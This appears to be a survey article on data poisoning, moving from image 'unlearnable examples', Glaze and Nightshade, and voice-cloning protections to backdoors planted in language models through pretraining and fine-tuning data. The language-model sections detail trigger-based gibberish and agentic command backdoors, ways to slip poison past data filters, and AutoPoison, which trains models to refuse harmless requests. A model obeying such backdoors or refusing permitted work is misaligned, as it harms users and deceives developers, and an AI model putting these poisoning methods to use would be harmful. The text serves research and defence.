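Shen, Zhu and Ma designed *TensorClog* to stop a network from learning a user's data at all. A record whose gradient is zero has no effect on the parameters. In outline, the owner looks for a change $\delta$ to each picture $x$ with label $y$ that solves

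$$\min_{\delta} \; \big\| \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y) \big\| + \lambda\, d(x,\, x+\delta)$$

The first term is the size of the gradient. The second penalises visible differences, with weight $\lambda$. Shen and colleagues wanted to make scraping less rewarding and to keep the network from learning private content. On CIFAR-10, training ended with a loss four times as high as on clean data and a test error 3.7 times as high. The altered pictures scored 0.99 on a standard index of visual similarity, where 1 means identical.

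The gradient depends on $\theta$, which the owner has to know or guess. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), TensorClog relies on the owner knowing the network's architecture, its pretrained weights, examples of its inputs and outputs, and the trainable layer's initialization method and initial values. Its effect drops sharply without this information. The method is therefore suited to attacking a victim who fine-tunes a public feature extractor.

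Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, tried the same objective on a network trained from scratch. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, while random noise of the same size lowered it to 91%. Other groups' tests of TensorClog gave accuracies from 48% to 89%, so its strength seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

### Noise that leaves nothing to correct

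*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows how to shrink the gradient without knowing the victim's parameters. Classifiers usually train on the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right label. The gradient on the right label's score then has size $1-p$, which is 0.5 for a picture with $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 for one with $p = 0.99$. If the noise makes every picture very easy to classify, these gradients are close to zero and training barely changes the network.

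Huang and colleagues call this error-minimising noise, and they look for it by solving

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. In the usual poisoning problem the attacker and the trainer want opposite things. Here the noise and the surrogate network's parameters both lower the same loss, which makes the problem much easier to solve. For CIFAR-10 the procedure is:

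1. Start a surrogate network with random parameters.
2. Train it for ten steps on the pictures with their current noise.
3. Hold the parameters still. Nudge each picture's pixels 20 times in the direction that lowers its loss, and cut back any change larger than $\epsilon$.
4. Return to step 2, and stop once the surrogate gets fewer than 1% of the noisy pictures wrong.

The surrogate trains only briefly in each round, because with more training it would learn the pictures themselves, and the loss would be low even without the noise.

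A ResNet-18 trained on the altered data reached 19.9% accuracy, compared with 94.8% on clean data. The noise also worked against other architectures, such as DenseNet-121, which reached 20.3%. Huang and colleagues also made a class-wise version, which adds the same pattern to every picture in a class. This lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.4%. Generating the class-wise noise took about a tenth of the time needed to train a model, compared with about 60% for individual noise. However, anyone can see the class-wise pattern by averaging the pictures in a class.

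### Cat features under the label "dog"

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a finished model err, so it normally belongs to evasion attacks. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used such inputs as training data instead. They trained a network on clean pictures, froze its parameters at $\theta^*$, and altered the pictures to make that network as wrong as possible:

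$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This removes the inner training problem. A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures reached 6.25% accuracy, compared with 94.56% when trained on clean ones. Huang and colleagues had tried the same kind of noise on individual pictures and found that networks still learned. They took 20 optimisation steps per picture, while Fowl and colleagues took 250, which may explain the difference.

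Accuracy below chance means the network learned something wrong. The noise added to a dog picture may contain faint features that networks use to recognise cats. The picture keeps the label "dog", so the new network learns that those features mean "dog" and later classifies real cats as dogs. To test this explanation, Fowl and colleagues relabelled each poisoned picture with the wrong class that the frozen network assigned to it. Accuracy rose from 6% to 76%. A scraper couldn't relabel the pictures this way, because doing so requires a network trained on the clean data.

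On the full ImageNet dataset of 1,000 classes, the attack lowered accuracy from 67% to 37%. A variant that pushes every picture of one class towards the same wrong class lowered it to 1.5%. Even when each pixel changed by at most 4 steps, this variant lowered accuracy to 3.6%.

### Shortcuts and straight lines

Error-minimising and adversarial noise have opposite objectives but nearly the same effect. To find what they have in common, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, trained linear classifiers on the noise alone, giving each piece the label of its picture. A linear classifier can only compare weighted sums of pixel values. Training accuracy was 100% on error-minimising noise and at least 91% on adversarial noise, but only 50% on clean pictures.

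This suggests that the noise works as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but is absent later. A network might similarly learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Invisible noise can be easy to learn because its small changes add up across the picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Suppose the owner raises or lowers each by 8 according to a random pattern assigned to the class. A detector that adds up the values, each multiplied by the sign of its change in the pattern, gets $8 \times 3072 = 24{,}576$ from the noise. The picture's own values may differ from their average by 60 or so, but these differences mostly cancel in the sum and contribute only about $60\sqrt{3072} \approx 3{,}300$.

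Yu and colleagues then generated noise without a surrogate network. For each class, they picked a random corner of a high-dimensional cube, scattered points around it, turned the points into blocky patterns and added them faintly to the pictures. This took under three seconds for a subset of ImageNet, compared with more than 28,000 seconds for error-minimising noise, and the noise was about as effective. It mostly failed without the blocks, because random cropping and flipping during training spoiled the pattern.

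| Training data (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Accuracy measured by Fowl and colleagues | Accuracy measured by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 94.69% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% | 48.07% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% | 19.93% |
| Adversarial noise | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Blocky random patterns | not tested | 13.54% |

So linear noise is enough, but not necessary. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues found a counterexample in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), where each pixel of the noise is computed from its neighbours by a rule that differs between classes. A linear classifier fitted only 40% of this noise, compared with 54% of clean pictures, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the noisy pictures still reached only 14% accuracy. A small convolutional network can separate the patterns, so "simple" may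 describe effective noise better than "linear".

They also doubted that networks ignore the pictures. They froze the feature extractors of networks trained on altered data and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean pictures. An untrained extractor gave 36% accuracy. Extractors trained on adversarial noise gave up to 70%, so they had learned a good deal about the pictures despite their very low scores. Those trained on error-minimising noise gave 40% or less. An owner who cares about privacy, and not only about spoiling a competitor's model, should therefore prefer error-minimising noise, even though adversarial noise looks stronger on the usual measure.

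Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, raise another problem for the linear account. Linear classifiers trained on such data still get more than 30% accuracy on clean pictures, while deep networks fall to about 10%. They propose measuring mutual information, which is how much a picture's clean features reveal about its altered ones. Across the methods they tested, lower mutual information generally went with lower accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78), and both fell further in deeper networks. There are exceptions, and a correlation over about ten methods can't establish the cause. But noise they designed to lower mutual information reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%.

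### Getting the accuracy back

Adversarial training is the oldest effective countermeasure. At every step, the trainer finds the small change to each picture that most increases the current model's loss, and trains on the changed picture. If changes of 8 brightness steps can erase or reverse a shortcut, the model can't rely on it and has to learn from the rest of the picture. However, adversarial training takes much more computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76% to 48% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

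*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) tried to make the noise withstand adversarial training by adding a third level to the optimisation problem. The noise minimises the loss that remains after the adversarial trainer has made its worst change, which gives a min-min-max problem. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues changed some settings of the adversarial training and still got 87% accuracy from training on the altered data, as high as the same training gives with clean data.

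They also proposed a much cheaper countermeasure for linear shortcuts, orthogonal projection. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the altered pictures, which gives one weight pattern per class. Those patterns closely resemble the noise. The trainer then removes from each picture whatever lies along them:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions that span the ten patterns. The picture loses 10 of its 3,072 dimensions and, with luck, all of the shortcut.

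| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimising, individual | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Robust error-minimising | 26.9% | 87.1% | 25.8% |
| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| One changed pixel per class | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |
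| One pixel plus error-minimising | 20.1% | 12.2% | 39.4% |

The one-pixel method changes a single pixel by far more than adversarial training covers, but a linear classifier finds the change immediately. The method combined with error-minimising noise resisted both countermeasures better than anything else in the table. Orthogonal projection also fails against autoregressive noise, a weakness that *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) tried to fix.

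Simple compression works surprisingly well against this noise. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested greyscale conversion and JPEG compression against 12 kinds of noise, and using whichever worked better for each kind restored model accuracy to about 82% on average. Greyscale conversion removes noise that differs between the colour channels, while JPEG discards fine detail that people barely notice, including much of the noise. Noise designed to withstand compression was harder to remove but still did not protect the data reliably.

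Trainers can also purify pictures with a generative model. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step, can cover the owner's noise with fresh random noise and then remove both. A variational autoencoder compresses each picture and rebuilds it, ideally without the owner's noise. In a June 2026 test, *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), purification with an autoencoder, a detection-based method and orthogonal projection neutralised most older kinds of noise. The paper's own noise, spread over both coarse and fine detail, held up best. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026), from May 2026, also found the older methods fragile under five countermeasures and claimed to outperform 12 of them.

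A trainer who starts from a pretrained network may not need any countermeasure, because the network already has useful features and is less likely to learn a shortcut. Most of these experiments train networks from scratch. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that pretraining weakens unlearnable examples and, to overcome this, proposed noise that ties each picture to a wrong label. That noise survived moderate JPEG compression but weakened at the harshest setting, where the pictures looked damaged. Each new method in this field has beaten the countermeasures its designers tried, but the record of earlier methods gives little reason to expect that to last.

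### When only some of the data is protected

Data owners rarely control a whole training set. Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on all the images reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for one trained on only the clean 20%. The 40,000 altered images therefore added 2.6 points, whereas clean ones would have added over 10. With 40% of the images altered, the network reached 93.1%, barely below the accuracy it would reach on entirely clean training data.

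When only some of the pictures are altered, a saboteur who wants to ruin the model fails, because the clean pictures are enough to train it. But an owner who wants their own pictures to contribute nothing mostly succeeds. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) proposes attacks meant to lower the model's accuracy even when the attacker can alter only part of the data.

Protecting an entire class works better. When Yu and colleagues altered one class of ten, the network recognised only 2.7% of new pictures from that class and 94.7% of the others. Face recognition is a more realistic example, since each person is a class. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people among 10,575, and the resulting model named those 50 correctly 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still tell fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had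 learned good facial features from the other 10,525 people, and such features also work on people outside the training data. Face cloaks, which try to hide individuals, have the same difficulty.

### Attempts at guarantees

Once an owner publishes a picture, scrapers can keep a copy and wait for better countermeasures. Testing a protection against today's countermeasures is weak evidence that it will withstand next year's, so some researchers have looked for proofs.

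*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tries to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of data. If the distributions of altered cat and dog pictures overlapped completely, no training method could separate them. Noise too faint to see can't create that much overlap, because a person can still tell the altered pictures apart. In the paper's test, adversarial training on the altered data gave 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below the result for the original data. A model with that accuracy has clearly learned a lot, though the paper calls it largely unusable.

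In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) certify an upper limit on accuracy that holds, with high confidence, for models whose parameters lie within a certain distance of a surrogate's. The certificate doesn't cover models whose parameters lie further away, which a trainer might produce, for instance, by starting from a different pretrained network or by cleaning the data first.

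Researchers have not settled what should count as unlearnable. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) argues that low accuracy on one classification task is too weak a test, because shortcuts are only one way to prevent learning and happen to suit classification. It measures unlearnability by how training changes a model's parameters. By this measure, adversarial noise doesn't make data truly unlearnable, which fits the finding that networks trained on such data still acquire useful features.

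### Glaze and Nightshade

Somebody can fine-tune a text-to-image model on a few dozen of an artist's works and then generate new pictures in the same style. Lowering a classifier's accuracy doesn't prevent this. Shan, Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2023) built *Glaze* to protect artists from such copying. The software redraws a work in a very different style, for example turning a charcoal portrait into something like a Van Gogh. It then alters the original slightly so that an image generator's feature extractor gives it features close to those of the redrawn version. A model fine-tuned on the altered works learns the other style, although people still see the original one.

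Style has no simple accuracy score, so more than 1,000 artists judged the imitations. Glaze disrupted mimicry in over 92% of cases, and in over 85% when the imitator used countermeasures.

*Nightshade*, from the same group, is designed to damage models that train on the altered pictures. For example, it changes pictures of dogs until their features match those of cats, but keeps the caption "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when asked for dogs. A large model trains on billions of pictures, but relatively few may show any one concept, and the team needed fewer than 100 poisoned pictures to corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL. They measured success by having people and an image classifier check whether the output showed what the prompt described. The damage also spread to related words, such as "puppy".

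Both tools rely on faint noise, so the countermeasures to unlearnable examples apply here too. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined similar protections against textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new "word" from a handful of pictures. JPEG compression replaced the chosen changes with what looked like random errors, and moved the pictures' features back towards those of natural images. Hönig, Rando and colleagues got past Glaze and similar tools with off-the-shelf methods in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). One method adds random noise to a picture and then upscales it with ordinary software. The Glaze team responded with an update meant to resist that attack.

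*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detects and removes protections that are added by tools anyone can download. The researchers ran Nightshade and other tools on clean pictures to make as many before-and-after pairs as they wanted, then trained a network on the pairs to output only the added noise. If the output is nearly blank, the picture is probably unprotected. Otherwise, LightShed subtracts the noise and returns a picture fit for training. It detected Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and also removed protections added by tools it hadn't seen in training, including Glaze.

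Detection alone might suit many artists, since a company that finds protected pictures and discards them has done what the artists wanted. The protection fails if the company can remove it and train on the pictures. The developers of Glaze and Nightshade have long said that Glaze is no permanent solution, and that Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed data more expensive to use than licensed data. After LightShed appeared, Shan told *MIT Technology Review* that such tools are a deterrent, meant to create enough obstacles that companies would rather deal with artists. That defence is reasonable if cleaning the pictures stays costly or unreliable, but LightShed suggests that cleaning may soon be cheap and reliable, at least for protections whose software is public.

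### Recorded voices

Voice cloning comes in two forms that need different protection, depending on whether the system trains on the victim's speech. Many systems do not. They take a few seconds of someone's speech, compute a list of numbers describing the voice, and read any text aloud in that voice. Protecting a recording from these systems is strictly an evasion attack. *AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) adds faint sound that shifts those numbers towards another speaker. Success is measured by how often the cloned speech fails to pass as the victim's, according to speaker-verification software and human listeners. AntiFake reported a rate of over 95% against five speech generators.

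Other systems fine-tune on a longer collection of recordings, and the owner can poison this training data. *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies error-minimising noise to the recordings, much as Huang and colleagues did to pictures. A system trained on these recordings then produces unclear speech.

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks protections of the first kind. Existing purification methods removed much of the added sound but also distorted the voice, which made the clones less convincing. Fan and colleagues added a second stage that uses the sequence of speech sounds in the recording to bring the purified audio closer to natural speech. Their clones passed as the victim more often.

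## Language models that answer with gibberish or refusals

Developers train language models mostly on text from the web, where anyone can publish. To stop a model from giving useful answers, an attacker can teach it to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appears, or to refuse harmless requests in fluent, polite language. Making a model write endlessly or reason at excessive length is a different attack, meant to raise computing costs. Researchers have measured the gibberish attack most thoroughly. They implanted it in models with up to 13 billion parameters using only 250 documents, and the models still work normally when the trigger is absent. Activists who want to make language models worse at everything have a much harder task.

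A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. A method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of answers people preferred and lowers that of answers they rejected. Developers often check post-training data by hand, but nobody can read the trillions of tokens of web text used in pretraining. An outsider is therefore most likely to succeed in poisoning the pretraining data, but the effect then has to survive post-training.

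### Random text after a trigger

Each poison document contains the trigger followed by random text. The model can't predict random tokens, so it minimizes its loss by giving a small probability to each of many tokens. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so the model learns to do this only when the trigger appears earlier in the text. When a prompt contains the trigger, the model picks each next token almost at random.

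Researchers measure success by the perplexity of the model's output. A judge model reads the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and gives each one a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is then

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the judge gives the tokens. If the judge gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001, the cube root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10. Fluent text scores low because it is fairly predictable, while random text scores very high. Perplexity doesn't detect every kind of useless answer, because a fluent refusal or a well-written falsehood also scores low.

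In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Their poison imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. An attacker wouldn't know how the developer formats conversations in post-training, so the researchers used the formats of five other chatbots. They then trained every model on clean data with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means roughly that the model scoring the responses gave the average token a probability below 1%.

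When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the finished models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish. Poison at 0.01% worked about as well, and 0.001%, or a million tokens, was still clearly effective. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones on this measure, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger would probably miss the backdoor in routine tests.

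An attacker might well be able to supply that much poison. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia by editing pages shortly before the site's regular snapshots, which developers use for training. They calculate that these edits could poison up to 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an openly documented language model.

They also suggest that publishers could use the trigger defensively. Many chatbots search the web and read the pages they find before answering, so a publisher could put the trigger on its own pages to make a chatbot that retrieved one produce gibberish instead of a summary. But somebody would first have to poison the chatbot's pretraining data. The trigger would also have to appear on public pages, and an operator who noticed the problem could delete it from retrieved text. A text watermark would work better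 for a publisher who wants evidence of copying rather than disruption.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Larger models usually train on more data, so poisoning a fixed percentage of it takes more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* whether attackers need that many. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of data. Training each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poison documents and three random seeds produced 72 models.

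Each poison document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. After training, the researchers gave the models 300 prompts from other documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. A perplexity increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poison documents, but the attack failed with 100.

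The poison documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained $250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000$ tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the share of poison

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a 600-million-parameter model. The attack still worked when their share fell by a factor of more than 20.

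The 2024 results fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with a million poison tokens but not with 100,000, while Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 but not with 168,000.

A possible explanation is that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution by clean data. It probably also matters that clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Extra clean documents train the model further on ordinary prediction, but they don't directly contradict what it learns about the trigger from the poison.

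Souly and colleagues found much the same with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They started from a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When they implanted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning, it needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

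Both behaviours are simple and easy to measure. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could test for it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests can be tested only after the model has learned to refuse them. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

### Does the backdoor survive post-training?

Souly and colleagues tested whether further training removes the German backdoor and one that makes a model obey harmful requests, but they did not test a gibberish backdoor. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data. They also fine-tuned models on German questions with English answers, to imitate post-training that suppresses bad behaviour. The backdoor almost disappeared from the 6.9-billion-parameter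 model, and 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But these examples taught the opposite of the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer can write them only after guessing what that behaviour is. The harmful-request backdoor, which the researchers had fine-tuned into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, almost disappeared after further fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples.

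In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, the gibberish backdoor survived post-training that didn't specifically target it. A backdoor meant to make the same models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive, so persistence seems to depend a good deal on the behaviour the backdoor triggers.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour. The attacker wants an agent that runs commands on a user's computer to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

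The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 runs for 92.7% of prompts containing a file path with a certain company's name in it, and for 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Any single run was less likely to succeed. With the file-path trigger, the 32-run success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

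The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Imitation conversations, which had worked for gibberish, reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule from prose as if it were a fact, and that clean training conversations don't correct it.

So a developer can't rely on post-training to remove a backdoor, even when it includes reinforcement learning. The study didn't test gibberish, which may well be easier to preserve because any random text will do, while the command has to be exact. The command also needed far more poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents containing about 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued it for only 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, again in 32 attempts and in a single training run. Souly and colleagues made a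 much larger model produce gibberish with less poison.

### Getting poison through the filters

In these experiments, the researchers put poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish it and hope that it survives the developer's filters. Developers usually extract the main text from each web page and remove duplicates. They then apply rules about length, repetition and language, and often use a classifier to discard low-quality pages.

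Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They didn't post anything on real sites. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

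- Their software detected comments on 3.4% of pages.
- When a page had comments, the planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases.
- After extraction, 5.5% of these pages passed all the remaining filters.

This gives $0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$, or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

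But 250 comments, averaging 37.5 words each, contain much less poison than 250 of the documents Souly and colleagues used, which averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also used fluent text in this test, and the filters seem to have rejected the pages mostly for reasons other than the poison, since pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

Random text should be easier to catch than fluent text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter might detect their gibberish, though they expect a determined attacker to find ways around any fixed list of filters. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, the gibberish and its trigger survived in only 1.2% of cases, while fluent false claims that one product or company is better than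 another survived in 65.3%.

Other filters are easy to evade. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested text from crawler tarpits, which trap web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of this incoherent text passed the filters, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised that to 91.9%. Tarpit text contains mostly real words, so strings of random tokens might not pass as often. Even so, the result suggests that such filters check a page's format more than its meaning.

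### Poison Fountain and damage without a trigger

Some people want to damage language models in general, whereas most artists who use Nightshade want to protect their own work. In January 2026, the press began to report on Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty text and computer code. Website owners can configure their servers to send this material to AI companies' crawlers. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's website describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and states the aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

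The service has no trigger, and its output reads like normal documentation or source code. It is meant to cause a model trained on enough of this output to make more mistakes everywhere. *Anti-AI in the Wild* measured how faulty the material is and whether it can get into training data. The researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. Of those 322, 68.0% contained invented facts, broken logic or misused software functions. Six language models given the same criteria agreed poorly with the human judges, so a developer can't easily automate this check.

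The researchers also ran Poison Fountain's faulty code through the filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code. 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from public repositories. StarCoder2's training code comes from these repositories, not ordinary web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to them. At least one tool already does this automatically. The researchers also searched Common Crawl, a public archive from which many developers take their web text, and found 564 documents from three known sources of tarpit text or poison. Websites that use these tools without saying so may have added more.

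These figures show that some poison can get into training data, but not whether a model trained on it performs worse. The 250-document result doesn't show that either, for two reasons.

Researchers judge a backdoor partly by whether it leaves the model's normal behaviour unchanged. Souly and colleagues tested a model with the German backdoor on eight standard tests of ability, and its scores were within one percentage point of the original model's. This suggests that a small amount of poison can create a hidden behaviour with almost no damage to the model's general abilities.

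Second, little other training data contradicts backdoor poison. If the trigger is a string that nobody else uses, the poison documents are the model's only source of information about it. In contrast, thousands of correct examples of a popular programming function contradict Poison Fountain's false statement about it. To make the model worse in general, the poison has to outweigh correct data on a great many subjects. Attacks that try to raise a classifier's error on ordinary inputs face the same difficulty, and 3% poison lowered the accuracy of large image classifiers by only a few points.

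Experiments with a narrower kind of untriggered poison point the same way. Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer one company or brand over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models on text that included a small share of biased answers and compared the probabilities the models gave to favourable statements about each side. This attack used about as much text as two of the backdoor experiments:

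| What the poison was meant to cause | Poison tokens | Model and clean data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | Perplexity rose by more than 200, measured before post-training |
| An attacker's command after a rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Command appeared for 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, after post-training |
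| Preference for one brand, no trigger (Graf and colleagues) | 520,000 | 1.3 billion parameters, 52 billion tokens | Preference rose from 52.5% to 63.7%, but was only 2.3 points above a clean model's after fine-tuning |

The models and measures differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But even a bias about three pairs of rivals mostly faded after fine-tuning, and Poison Fountain aims to do much broader damage. The amount of poison needed may also grow with the training set. If general damage required poisoning 0.1% of a set of ten trillion tokens, activists would have to get ten billion poison tokens past the filters, or ten million pages of a thousand tokens each.

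Critics also worry that poisoning could harm systems it wasn't aimed at. TechRadar's August 2026 feature *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that poisoning may do more harm to specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies than to the big chatbots, because specialised systems often learn from narrower datasets and go through fewer security checks. This is an opinion, and the article doesn't cite a case of it happening, but the reasoning is plausible. A thousand faulty documents are a tiny share of a large company's training data but could be a large share of a small specialist dataset, and a small developer has less money to spend on cleaning its data.

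Researchers and small developers also use Common Crawl, so poison aimed at large companies can reach them. Even a careful crawler may not be able to avoid it, because Poison Fountain's own server returns generated material when a crawler requests robots.txt, the file where websites usually list the pages that crawlers should skip.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a refusal caused by an attacker may look like excessive caution by the developer if it gives a reason.

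Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed how to produce such refusals in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. Their method, AutoPoison, targets the example requests and answers used in supervised fine-tuning. The attacker takes a harmless request, adds an instruction to explain why it can't be answered, and gives both to a capable chatbot, which writes a plausible excuse. The attacker then removes the added instruction and keeps the excuse as the answer to the original request. For instance, a training record might pair a request to summarize a news story with a polite explanation that an AI can't verify the facts.

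This poison is hard to detect with a perplexity filter because it is fluent and relevant to the request. Shu and colleagues poisoned up to 10% of about 52,000 examples and fine-tuned models with up to 6.7 billion parameters on them. The poisoned models refused new requests and gave a reason more often than models fine-tuned on clean data.

The attack needs no trigger, so it can affect every user, but that also makes it easier for the developer to notice. The attacker must also be able to get records into the fine-tuning data, for example by contributing to a public collection. Ten per cent is a large share, though in a collection of this size it is only about 5,200 records.

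Developers can test for over-refusal with questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process. But a rise in refusals is weak evidence of poisoning, because ordinary fine-tuning can cause it too. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused 6% of such questions before fine-tuning and 29% after fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. A version fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, refused 39%, although that poison was meant to make the model obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. With only 100 test questions and one model of each kind, the gap between 29% and 39% could easily be due to chance.

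A better defence is to inspect the fine-tuning data. Refusals tend to use similar wording, and a person or a classifier can check whether each refused request was harmful. This is practical for tens of thousands of examples, but not for trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

### Blocking answers through a document database

An attacker can also cause refusals without changing the training data. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. If outsiders can add documents to the database, such as through a public wiki or customer reviews, they can influence the answers.

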